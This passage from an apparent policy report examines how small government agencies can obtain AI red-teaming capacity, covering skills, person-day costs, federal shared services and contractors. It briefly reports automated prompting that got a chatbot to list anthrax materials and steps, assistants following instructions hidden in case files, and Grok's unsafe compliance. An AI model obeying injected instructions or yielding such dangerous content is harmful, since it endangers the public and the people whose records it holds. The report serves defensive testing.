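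|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Working out why the model obeys some hidden instructions and ignores others | Testers send old prompts and give up when they fail |
| Application security | Attacking the website, search, logins and access rights | Testers examine the model and miss the search across all case files |
| Subject knowledge | Recognising which errors could license an unsafe electrician | A dangerous draft looks like a harmless one |
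| Statistics | Choosing the number of attempts and checking the automated grader | The agency closes a finding after 20 lucky retests |
| Legal advice | Settling permission, suppliers' terms and the use of personal data | A tester breaks the law, or the developer suspends the account |
| Computing | Running an isolated copy and thousands of attempts | Testers attack the live system or stop too early |
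| Model access | Seeing the filters and instructions as well as the replies | The results describe only an outsider on the first day |
| Clearances | None, unless the test draws on secret intelligence | On a classified system, the best testers cannot start work |

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, describes four UK AISI testers trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. A team like this needs programmers who can write the algorithm and someone who knows enough biology to judge whether the instructions would work.

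*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the law and AI research institute LawAI, sorts the technical specialists the US government might need in an AI crisis into eight groups. The licensing agency would mostly need three of them: model evaluation and red teaming, application security, and risk governance. People who are excellent in both AI and a second field are rare. One of LawAI's interviewees said US cyber agencies have an acute shortage of people who can manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity. An agency can instead pair a specialist from each field, but they need time to learn each other's vocabulary.

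Of the skills a review needs, subject knowledge is the easiest to overlook. FEMA, the US disaster agency, used a model to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Its officials found that the model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. According to GAO, they did not document these limitations, so another FEMA office using the same contract might have to discover them again.

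### How long exercises take and what they cost

The figures below mostly cover the attack itself.

| Exercise | Target | People and time | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI red team, 2026 | ChatGPT's safeguards against giving hacking advice | About six hours | – |
| GAO's covert test, 2026 | Four commercial platforms | Less than 12 hours per platform | – |
| UK AISI's Zero Energy range, 2026 | A simulated company network | One AI model, for a median of 15.4 hours | $168 per attempt (median) |
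| UK AISI's work with OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards against biological misuse in two products | May to August | – |
| Gray Swan's competition, 2025 | 22 models in 44 settings | Almost 2,000 people for a month | $171,800 in prizes |

Both sums understate the full cost of the exercise. The $168 paid for running the model, but not for the engineers who built the network. The competition's prizes came to less than 10 cents per attempt, and no agency could expect to hire professional testers at that rate.

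The attack can also be a small part of the work. GAO's investigators needed less than two working days per platform, but they tested in spring and published in November. In between, they had to check the plans and get the companies' responses.

A small agency can make a rough estimate of its own costs by counting days. For the licensing agency, a modest plan might look like this:

| Work | Person-days |
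|---|---|
| Scope and rules | 3 |
| Test copy with invented records | 5 |
| Attacks, by two testers for a week | 10 |
| Grading and ranking | 4 |
| Report | 2 |
| Retest | 4 |
| Time from a caseworker, a lawyer and the director | 4 |
| Total | 32 |

These numbers are assumptions, not averages from real exercises. The agency could price them using UK AISI's pay, which goes up to £145,000 a year for staff below senior level. That is about £660 a day over 220 working days, so 32 days would cost about £21,000 in salaries. A contractor would probably charge more to cover overheads, gaps between jobs and profit. The estimate leaves out the cost of repairs.

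A medium-sized exercise might cover a housing department's assistant that works in three languages and can change records. If the attacks, grading and retest each took three times as long and scoping took two more days, the total would be 70 days of work, or about £46,000. A large exercise might use five testers full-time for four months, about as long as UK AISI worked with OpenAI in 2025. That would take about 370 days of work and cost more than £240,000, excluding computing.

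An agency should ask suppliers to state the number of days for each step, since a low quotation may leave out the test copy or the retest. It also needs money for testing in later years. Officials on Project Linchpin, the US Army's programme to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure it will need over time. An agency can make the same mistake with testing if it pays for one exercise before launch and has no money left to test again when the contractor changes the model.

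### Defence and intelligence bodies

The US Defense Department can spread the cost of testers over many projects. A classified list that GAO sampled from included more than 200 AI-related activities at the department. One of them, Maven, analyses images to identify potential military targets for people to assess. Its officials built mixed teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers. They also tried several vendors' products under small contracts before committing to larger purchases.

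Maven's staff learned some of this by making mistakes. Early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. Legal, programme and contracting staff later spent two days working out which data and intellectual property rights the government needed, and officials still wanted more training. Few small agencies could spare that many people for two days to discuss one part of a contract.

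NSA has its own AI Security Center, but LawAI could not estimate how many specialists it employs because the work is secret. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that NSA has largely escaped steep cuts, although in 2025 it lost leaders in what the center calls a politically motivated purge. Executive Order 14409 gave NSA and CISA new duties in testing frontier models but did not specify how either would get the staff to carry them out.

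Defence bodies are better off than most, but they also have shortages. LawAI cites a 2023 GAO finding that the Defense Department had significant problems identifying its AI workforce. A department that does not know which employees understand AI may pay a contractor for skills it already has.

### National institutes

UK AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

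CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Congress set that figure as a maximum in the 2026 budget agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which provides at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, with "up to" $10 million of it going through the centre. NIST's budget presentation gives the centre's figure as $11 million. LawAI counted slightly more than 20 staff at the centre in late 2025, about one for every five technical specialists at UK AISI.

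The two governments differ somewhat less in capacity than in budget. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies through its taskforce, and NIST's other AI work produces methods that testers can use. UK AISI also funds outside researchers. But CAISI's small staff has to cover model evaluations, agent security, jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, while several developers keep releasing new models.

The gap may narrow, as NIST's 2027 budget request would raise the centre's funding to $28 million, about a third of UK AISI's. In June, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also authorise funding, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

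### Large civilian departments

In its April 2026 study, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and also interviewed officials at a fifth, the Commerce Department. Officials at all five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. All five agencies struggled to decide how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist because AI services vary so much.

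The shortage caused problems during purchasing, before anyone could red-team a product. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who were buying AI to help assess benefits claims, struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. Officials at CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts when buying a tool to detect unusual network activity, and reported delays as a result.

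GAO's sample of five agencies cannot represent the whole government. GAO also started with problems that most of the five had raised and then checked whether the others shared them, so their agreement is less surprising. But it chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because their AI purchasing was relatively mature, so departments with less experience are unlikely to be doing better.

FEMA wanted generative AI to help draft plans for reducing disaster damage in local communities. Officials said awarding a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they used an existing one. That contract limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

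To get the missing contract term, FEMA needed either someone who understood AI testing when officials wrote the original contract, or time to negotiate a new one. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the standard federal purchasing rules can take two years to award. Hiring a red team after the award would not have given FEMA the missing term. FEMA might still have tested the tool itself, but it would have needed the kind of experts that officials at all five agencies found hard to get.

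The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, tried to add experts by recruiting about 50 people to its AI Corps in 2024. LawAI reports that a number of them have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave.

### CISA's losses and the White House task force

Agencies without testers often turn to CISA, which has become much weaker. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left that year. CISA was also not among the agencies that received initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Brennan Center, the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials.

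The administration has since sent mixed signals about rebuilding CISA. The president's budget for the following year proposed cutting as much as $707 million and 766 full-time jobs, but CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told employees the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. By September, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Andersen was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. More regional staff could help states and cities, but they may not know how to red-team a language model.

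According to Axios, some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts. Restoring staff numbers would therefore not be enough if the new employees lacked AI skills.

In October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the group would have difficulty with both expertise and partnerships. A month later, experts warned that without CISA it could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). A task force can help direct testers to the most urgent work, but it does not by itself give the government more testers.

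### Small agencies, states and cities

The Small Business Administration (SBA) had trouble publishing an inventory of its AI uses, a much simpler task than red teaming. GAO's May 2026 report on AI in small business programmes found that SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, although requirements for one had been developing since 2020. SBA officials could not say why they had published nothing earlier, citing missing documentation and turnover among the staff responsible.

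An agency needs an inventory of its AI systems to plan reviews of them. SBA also paused all its AI use in March 2025 to check it against new executive orders and priorities. The pause was still in force in April 2026, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects testing the security, value and performance of AI tools.

A pause is an easy way for an agency to avoid risks it cannot assess. But it leaves staff without useful tools, and some may use public chatbots through their own accounts, where the agency can't see what they upload. The licensing agency is far smaller than SBA, and one person there might keep the inventory, run the network and order the laptops. If that person left, the agency could lose most of its knowledge of the assistant.

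Local governments vary even more. New York City had a technology office and built its own chatbot, but the comptroller still found weak oversight and testing. A small town may have a single IT officer, and its first AI system may arrive as a new feature in software it already uses. GSA's supplier of building maintenance software similarly offered it a chatbot it had not asked for. GSA has contracting staff and AI specialists who can examine such an offer, but a town clerk may learn of a new feature only when it appears on the screen.

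States and towns may also depend on federal tools that they had no part in testing. FEMA's planning tool was for local communities, but they did not negotiate its contract. FEMA could not share its damage model's results with state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights.

### Why capacity is so unequal

Pay is the most obvious cause. LawAI reports that top researchers at frontier AI companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal pay is capped at six. Frontier companies employ hundreds of people on safety and security, who get to study the newest models.

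UK AISI shows that governments can still attract some top researchers. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages, according to The Star. But UK AISI can offer access to unreleased models, powerful computers and expert colleagues, none of which the licensing agency has. The agency doesn't need top researchers, though, and LawAI finds that the pay gap is smaller for junior specialists.

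Hiring rules add delay. LawAI compared the three routes that it considers most useful for bringing outside experts into the US government quickly:

| Route | Who can join | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Excludes companies and independent researchers; usually takes three to six months |
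| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | Cannot do regular employees' work or fill staff shortages |
| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category, but often broad | The agency pays the full cost, on the government pay scale |

The limit on consultants is a particular problem for an agency with no tester, which could bring one in for a special project but not to fill a permanent gap in its staff. LawAI also found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess candidates, so an agency with no experts may struggle to recognise a good candidate.

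Security clearances take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. A tester who applies when a model is released may still be waiting when the next one comes out. Only US citizens can get these clearances, but most people in the United States with PhD-level AI skills were born abroad. Rules on past drug use exclude or discourage others.

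Conflict-of-interest rules also deter some candidates. Many AI specialists own shares or options in their employers, and an official who tests a company's model should not profit from the result. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, but few people would sell their shares for a three-month appointment. Contractors are not bound by the same rules as US federal employees, so an agency can often bring them in sooner, but it then has to check their financial interests itself.

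Even if salaries were equal and hiring were instant, small agencies would have too few systems to keep a tester busy. If each system needs 32 days of work a year, one system would occupy a full-time tester for about 15% of the year. A department with 40 systems would need almost six testers, enough for one to specialise in statistics and another in web security. A tester on £145,000 would cost the licensing agency that much for its one system, but about £21,000 per system if she could test seven. She would also get out of practice if she attacked only one assistant a year.

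### What automated tools can and cannot replace

Automated tools may make these shortages matter less. UK AISI's testers used automation to defeat the chatbot's refusals, and the models that took over the Zero Energy network needed no human help. A small agency could soon get better attacks from a cheap AI agent than from an inexperienced contractor.

In the licensing agency's plan, however, the attacks take only 10 of the 32 days. If tools carried out all the attacks and halved the time for building the test copy and for grading and ranking, 17.5 days of work would remain. Better tools could reduce this further by drafting scenarios and reports, but an AI attacker would add some work because somebody has to contain it.

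Other tasks need people who understand the agency or have authority over it. Someone has to decide which harms matter most, get permission from suppliers and define what counts as a successful attack. Someone who knows some statistics should check the automated grader, because its wrong results look as authoritative as its correct ones. The director still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and she needs someone without a stake in the product to explain that risk to her.

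Automation also changes the skills an agency needs, which could favour small agencies. The licensing agency may never employ a machine learning specialist, but its caseworkers already know what a forged certificate looks like and which mistakes could put an unsafe electrician in someone's home.

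## How small agencies obtain shared or outside capacity

The licensing agency's caseworkers know about electricians and forged certificates, but the agency must get most of the other skills it needs elsewhere. Its options depend partly on which government it belongs to. A small federal agency can use a testing platform that excludes state boards, while a town can get free help not meant for federal agencies. Most shared services examine the model or the cloud it runs on, and few examine what an agency builds on top of them, which is where the licensing agency's address leak was.

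### GSA's testing platform

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free trial. Federal staff can use several companies' models through one chatbot and connect their software to the same models. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) explains that the platform was meant to let agencies try models without each agency buying and authorising every model separately. Agencies joined the trial by signing a memorandum of understanding, according to GSA.

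For an agency without testers, the most useful part is the testing GSA does before it offers a model. FedScoop describes three evaluations: a safety test, which checks for problems such as hate speech, a test of how well the model answers questions, and red teaming. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* (2025), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, says his team tests a model without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), then with an ordinary one, and then with a hostile one. This shows how much the model's good behaviour depends on its instructions. GSA approves models by family, so an agency should ask whether the tests covered the exact version it plans to use.

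Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*, says agencies can also use the platform's console to run standard test suites themselves, compare models side by side and export the results for a review or an audit. USAi's *Console* also offers the USAi team's own tests and benchmarks. If the licensing agency were federal, these tools could spare it much of the first round of attacks on the model. It would still have to test its own search, filters and access rights, even if it built its assistant on a USAi model.

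On 18 March 2026, the US testing centre, then called CAISI, announced an agreement to support USAi. Under the agreement, the centre will give GSA tools and advice on methods, help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and help it test models in real federal work, according to GSA. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also lists plans for guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

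The best part of the agreement for small agencies is a promised set of guidelines and checklists that any agency can use to assess AI for its own work. Neither announcement gives a date for them. The centre has since lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings, so an agency that plans a launch around the checklists risks delay. GSA's plans for joint testing have also moved slowly. In September 2025, Whitman wrote that GSA was preparing joint evaluations with the centre and with CISA's red-teaming initiative, so that USAi users could supplement their own work with government-wide tests of resistance to attack. The March announcements do not mention CISA.

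### What USAi costs and whom it serves

USAi is no longer free. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported in September that agencies would pay a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use. In October, USAi's *Partnerships* page said GSA was still setting the rates. GSA's *Buy SI* price list, updated on 25 November, gives the same formula but no amount.

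Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argued that USAi is worth paying for because GSA handles the "boring" work of buying and testing and saves each agency months of authorization work (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). The argument is strongest for small agencies, because authorizing a model takes about as much work for 40 staff as for 40,000. But if GSA charges every agency the same platform fee, a small agency will pay far more per employee.

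Not every agency can join USAi immediately. In April, 15 agencies used it and others were on a waiting list. By June, more than 25 were using it, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026). GSA's *AI in action* (2025) says the platform can help participating agencies of any size, but state and local bodies cannot use it.

In FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025), Whitman said that agencies do not fully control a shared service, and that GSA would not necessarily prioritize unusual needs. He also said GSA did not want to run the platform in the long term and expected the market to take over. GSA has since turned the trial into a paid service, which suggests the platform will last longer. An agency should still export its test results regularly, in case it has to leave.

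### When a model is for sale but not on the platform

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, shows why agencies should not treat GSA's price list as a list of safe models. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler comments. GSA's safety team tried to reproduce the problem and find its cause. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025) reports that, after seeing the results, GSA's data office decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. GSA then offered it to agencies for 42 cents.

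Other GSA staff were less satisfied. In early 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* described a GSA report that had reached the agency's top officials. The report found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. Grok was still missing from USAi, largely because of safety concerns, although officials had told staff to put xAI's logo on the site. Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA had followed its procedures and would keep Grok in its catalogue.

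By April, Nextgov/FCW listed xAI among the companies whose models USAi offered. Readers could not tell from the list whether xAI had fixed the problems.

Central testing helped here, since it seems to have kept a doubtful model off the platform for months, and few small agencies could have done the same analysis. But an agency that looked only at the price list could have bought Grok without learning of the report. The Wall Street Journal also describes a classified NSA review from November 2024 that found security concerns specific to Grok and deterred parts of the Pentagon from using it. Small civilian agencies were not allowed to read that review, so they could not act on it. An agency should therefore ask for GSA's test results on a model before buying it through GSA.

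### Reusing an assessment of the cloud

FedRAMP lets many federal agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. The assessment covers matters such as encryption, logins and monitoring. The vendor usually pays for it and can recover the cost through its prices. Each agency still issues its own authorization to operate.

A 2022 law tells agencies to accept FedRAMP assessments by default. Agencies can still ask for more, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). This matters for AI because a vendor can protect its servers well and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in a certificate.

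In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) opened a fast track for chatbots that federal staff use routinely. To qualify, a vendor must show demand from at least five of the government's 24 largest agencies, or get a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It must also be able to meet the requirements within two months. Small agencies benefit when they want the same chatbot as the large ones. But a company that sells licensing software to five small agencies would not meet the demand test, so it would probably need to use the ordinary process.

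The fast track has been slower than its target. OpenAI planned to complete authorization of ChatGPT Enterprise at the "Low" level, for systems where a breach would do limited harm, by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected the track's first three authorizations in January. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced authorization at the "Moderate" level, which would probably suit the licensing agency better because its files contain home addresses.

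Bennet (2026) reports in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* that FedRAMP finalised the rules for 20x, its wider, faster process, in June. In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, had become the first company certified under the full process in "Class C", the nearest equivalent to Moderate. Once a service is certified, an agency can use the assessment without waiting for a new one.

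State and local governments have a counterpart in GovRAMP, a non-profit formerly called StateRAMP. The North Carolina Department of Administration (2026) says GovRAMP charges governments nothing, shares security assessments between them and publishes a list of authorised products. GovRAMP uses the same NIST catalogue of controls as federal agencies.

Some states have pressed vendors to take part. The Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026) said that after July 2026 the state would sign new contracts only with vendors that had shown progress towards GovRAMP's standards. A Nevada town with no bargaining power can benefit too, because a vendor that has prepared its security documents for the state can also show them to the town. However, a vendor that has made progress may not have finished, so the town should check the vendor's status on the list.

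Utah's chief information officer, Alan Fuller, says vendors' security documents have become better and more consistent since the state's requirements took effect in 2025. GovRAMP published his comments to promote its own programme, and better documents are only indirect evidence of better security. But consistent documents save time for a town with one IT officer, who can compare vendors without working through different formats.

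### Free help from CISA and information-sharing centres

CISA has long offered state and local governments and utilities free scans of their internet-facing systems for known flaws. These scans would help the licensing agency find an outdated web server, but they would not test whether an email could get the assistant to reveal someone's address. An agency can ask CISA for a penetration test of the assistant, but because CISA has lost staff, the agency should first find out how long it would have to wait.

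Section 2 of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The help could include access, "where appropriate", to covered frontier models, which are those that NSA judges to have advanced cyber capabilities.

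A rural hospital could use such a model to find weaknesses in its network before criminals do. But the hospital would need someone to run the model safely and fix the weaknesses, which the order does not provide. The order also depends on Congress for funding and gives nobody a right to the help. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so a town would have to rely on whatever services CISA chose to offer.

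The same section directed the Treasury, NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. Small agencies would benefit with little effort, because when a supplier fixes a flaw early, they would only have to install the fix. The clearinghouse would not test their AI assistants.

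Local governments have lost some free help. For years, the federal government paid for much of the work of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state and local bodies share warnings about attacks. CISA ended that support in September 2025, and the centre turned to paid membership. A town that doesn't join may learn later than members do that attackers have found a way into software it uses. Membership is probably good value for a town that has someone to read the warnings, but they don't replace testing the town's own systems.

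### Hiring testers and asking vendors for evidence

A specialist contractor can test the whole assistant, including the parts that shared services leave out. GSA's catalogue has a category for penetration tests and similar security work, and state and local governments can buy from it too. Not every company in that category knows how language models fail, so the agency should ask for an example of a prompt injection the testers found themselves.

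The licensing agency's plan takes 32 days of work, and its own staff supply four of them. If a testing contractor charged £1,200 a day, the other 28 would cost £33,600. An agency with only £10,000 could buy about eight days, perhaps one for scope, five for attacks, one for the report and one for the retest. The contractor who built the assistant would have to supply the test copy, and caseworkers would have to do the grading. With so little time, the testers should concentrate on the address leak and the hidden instruction and not test for rude drafts.

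Before it signs a contract, the agency can get some evidence of a product's security for almost no money. It could watch each bidder's product process the same ten invented case files, two of which contain hidden instructions. The bidders should not see the files beforehand. Two such files are far too few to measure an attack success rate, but a product that follows the hidden instructions in both needs more work before anyone pays for a full test.

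The agency should also ask for each vendor's latest red-team report, including any unresolved findings. Vendors may refuse because a leaked report could help attackers and competitors, but they may show it under a confidentiality agreement or let the agency read it on their premises. A small buyer has little power to insist, though the testing rights in GSA's contract clause can give federal agencies some help.

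### Public and crowdsourced exercises

The Pentagon has used its own medical staff as testers in a pilot run by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases, according to results the Pentagon announced in January 2025.

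These people could recognise a dangerous summary because they write and read clinical notes at work. The licensing agency could do the same on a small scale by having ten caseworkers spend an afternoon trying to make the test copy produce bad drafts, which would take five days of staff time in total. The exercise would be good at finding false advice and biased treatment, but caseworkers are unlikely to find a flaw in the search component.

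The number of findings is a poor measure of how safe the three models were, because one weakness can produce many reports and an agency would also need to know how many attempts people made. The Pentagon planned to use the findings to build datasets for testing future products. Those datasets could be more useful than the count.

Public events can bring in far more testers. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight companies' models. A permanent public programme, to which a town could submit its own assistant, is still a proposal. Someone would have to build a safe copy of each town's system, and the town would need time to fix serious flaws before thousands of strangers knew about them. Tests of general chatbots largely avoid both problems. A bug bounty for a small invited group would be easier to control.

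### Pooled buying and shared templates

Local governments can also help each other. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public bodies have joined. It offers free templates for AI policies and vendor agreements, and a fact sheet on which a vendor describes how its product works, what data the developer used and how well the product performs. A vendor that ignored one town's questions may answer a form that hundreds of possible customers use. But vendors fill in the form themselves, and a town clerk may not recognise a weak answer.

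Bodies that use the same product could save more by testing it together. Suppose six licensing boards use the same contractor's assistant, and 20 of the 32 days go on work that one team can do for all of them, such as planning and running the common attacks. Each board still needs 12 days for its own settings and records. Testing together would take 92 days of work, or about 15 per board, instead of 192. The boards would have to agree on who leads, who sees the findings and who pays if one board drops out.

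Federal agencies are supposed to share what they learn about buying AI in an online repository that GSA built. But the four agencies that GAO examined were not collecting those lessons, so a small agency searching the repository for a contract term on testing may not find what it needs.

GSA has also negotiated discounts that state and local governments can use. Its November price list gives 40% off usage of Anthropic's Claude Enterprise until January 2029 and 50% off ChatGPT Enterprise until December 2028. Neither discount covers testing, but an agency could spend some of the savings on it.

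### Singapore's pairs of users and testers

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. Each pair tested a particular application, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, in the setting where people would use it. Most of the American services described so far test the model or the cloud and leave the agency to test the application.

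The pairs found that deciding what to test was a large part of the work. Ready-made test data rarely fit, so they often had to create their own. They also learned that testers should check an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, and that people need to check automated graders carefully. The licensing agency would have faced all these problems. For example, a tester who looked only at the assistant's finished drafts might not notice that it had opened a stranger's file.

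The pilot is imperfect evidence. The organisations volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most to hear bad news, and the testing companies wanted future customers. Seventeen cases are too few to show which kinds of tester work best. Many participants were large organisations whose technical staff could explain their systems, whereas the licensing agency would have to rely on its contractor to do this. Still, the foundation thought well enough of the approach to open a continuing programme in July 2025. A state government could run a similar programme for its towns, paying for the first few tests and publishing the methods.

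### Universities, research centres and reserves

Several American universities run cybersecurity clinics, in which supervised students help local governments and non-profits for free. Students can map a system, write a threat model and run simple attacks, but they need close supervision when they handle real personal data. Clinics also follow the academic calendar, so an agency that needs a retest in July may have to wait until autumn. Indiana has used university staff to assess the cybersecurity of its local governments and could extend this arrangement to AI.

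Federally funded research centres, including MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, have much more experience and already work on AI and cybersecurity for national security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists points out that their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The same restrictions make them hard for a small agency to hire. The agency can read their published guidance for free, but it would usually need approval from their government sponsor to use their staff.

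Reserves of experts could help with short, urgent jobs. Michigan and Ohio, for example, have volunteer teams that help local bodies after cyberattacks. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a federal reserve of technologists who would each work 38 days a year for the government. In that time, one member could do about one exercise the size of the licensing agency's. That would be enough to help in an emergency, but testing small agencies' systems every year would take hundreds of members. Executive Order 14409 instead directed the federal personnel office to widen the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists for federal agencies.

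Agencies can immediately download free tools such as UK AISI's Inspect, which can run an agency's own tests and record the results. Using Inspect requires some programming. The licensing agency could pay a contractor to write 50 attacks specific to the agency in Inspect and rerun them after every change of model. This would probably be cheaper than buying a new exercise each time.

### Proposals for independent assessors

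The Federation of American Scientists published two proposals in autumn 2026 that would increase the supply of independent testing. In one, Mingyan Liu proposes that the outside assessors of NSA's standards for frontier models come from federally funded research centres that the Defense Department would choose. Liu accepts that this would take more time and money, but thinks the increase is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

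The other proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), is broader. It would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private AI auditors and assign them to companies. Participating companies would pay for the audits through fees.

Companies could no longer choose their own auditors, which would remove the main conflict of interest of hired specialists. But the fee scheme is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. Government buyers could discourage this by preferring companies that take part. Small agencies would then get better evidence about models without paying for it. Neither proposal would test an agency's own assistant, although accrediting auditors might help a small agency recognise a competent contractor.

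### The routes compared

| Route | Status | Who may use it | Cost to the agency | Time | Left for the agency to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAi | Operating | Federal agencies | Platform fee plus usage | Possible wait to join | Test its own application |
| FedRAMP | Operating | Federal agencies | Usually nothing directly | Short if the service is already certified | Test the model and the application |
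| GovRAMP | Operating | State and local bodies | Nothing | Short if the product is already listed | Test the model and the application |
| CISA's scans and assessments | Operating, with fewer staff | Federal, state and local bodies and utilities | Nothing | Depends on the queue | Fix the flaws and test the AI |
| Help under section 2 of the executive order | Ordered in June 2026 | Federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure | Not stated | Guidance due within 30 days | Run the tools and fix the flaws |
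| Specialist contractor | Operating | Anyone with a budget | Perhaps £10,000 to £34,000 for a small system | Weeks, plus the purchase | Define the harms and accept the risk |
| Staff exercise | The Pentagon has run a pilot | Any body with willing staff | Staff time | An afternoon, plus preparation | Test the technical parts |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Operating | Anyone | Nothing | Immediate | Check the vendor's answers |
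| University clinic | Operating in some places | Mostly local bodies and non-profits | Usually nothing | Often a term | Supervise access and fix the flaws |
| Singapore's pairing | Pilot finished; successor opened in 2025 | Organisations that use generative AI | Depends on the arrangement | Usually weeks or months | Fix the flaws and retest |
| Independent clearinghouse | Proposal | AI companies, with agencies benefiting indirectly | Nothing directly | Unknown | Test its own application |

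For most small agencies, the best combination is probably a cloud service that someone else has already assessed, a model with published or shared test results, and a few days of a contractor's time on the agency's own setup. An agency that can afford only one of these should usually choose the contractor, because it can often get the other two by choosing its supplier carefully.

### Objections to depending on shared help

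An agency that relies on others for testing may lose some control over it. USAi went from a free trial to a paid service in just over a year, and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center also started charging. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 per agency a year. They now charge for usage, at a discount, and GSA's cheap offers for Gemini, Perplexity and Grok end in early 2027. By then, an agency may have built its work around a product and have no money to test a replacement.

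An agency can reduce the risk of depending on an outside tester by keeping its own threat table and records of tests and successful attacks in a form that another tester can use. It should also budget for next year's testing, even if this year's was free. These precautions won't make the agency independent, but without testers of its own it would have to rely on someone anyway, often the vendor that sold it the product.

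Shared testing can also expose every agency to the same mistake. If a central team has a 90% chance of finding a certain flaw in a product that 40 agencies use, there is a 10% chance that all 40 stay exposed while believing that an expert has checked. Suppose instead that four less skilled teams each have a 70% chance of finding the flaw and tell the others if they do. If their results are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

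Real teams are less independent than this, because many use the same public tools and lists of attacks. Even so, the calculation is a good reason to have a second team test widely used products. It is a weak argument against central testing, since most of the 40 agencies would otherwise have done no testing. GSA could get much of the benefit by paying a different team each year to attack the models on USAi, and by telling agencies what its own tests leave out.

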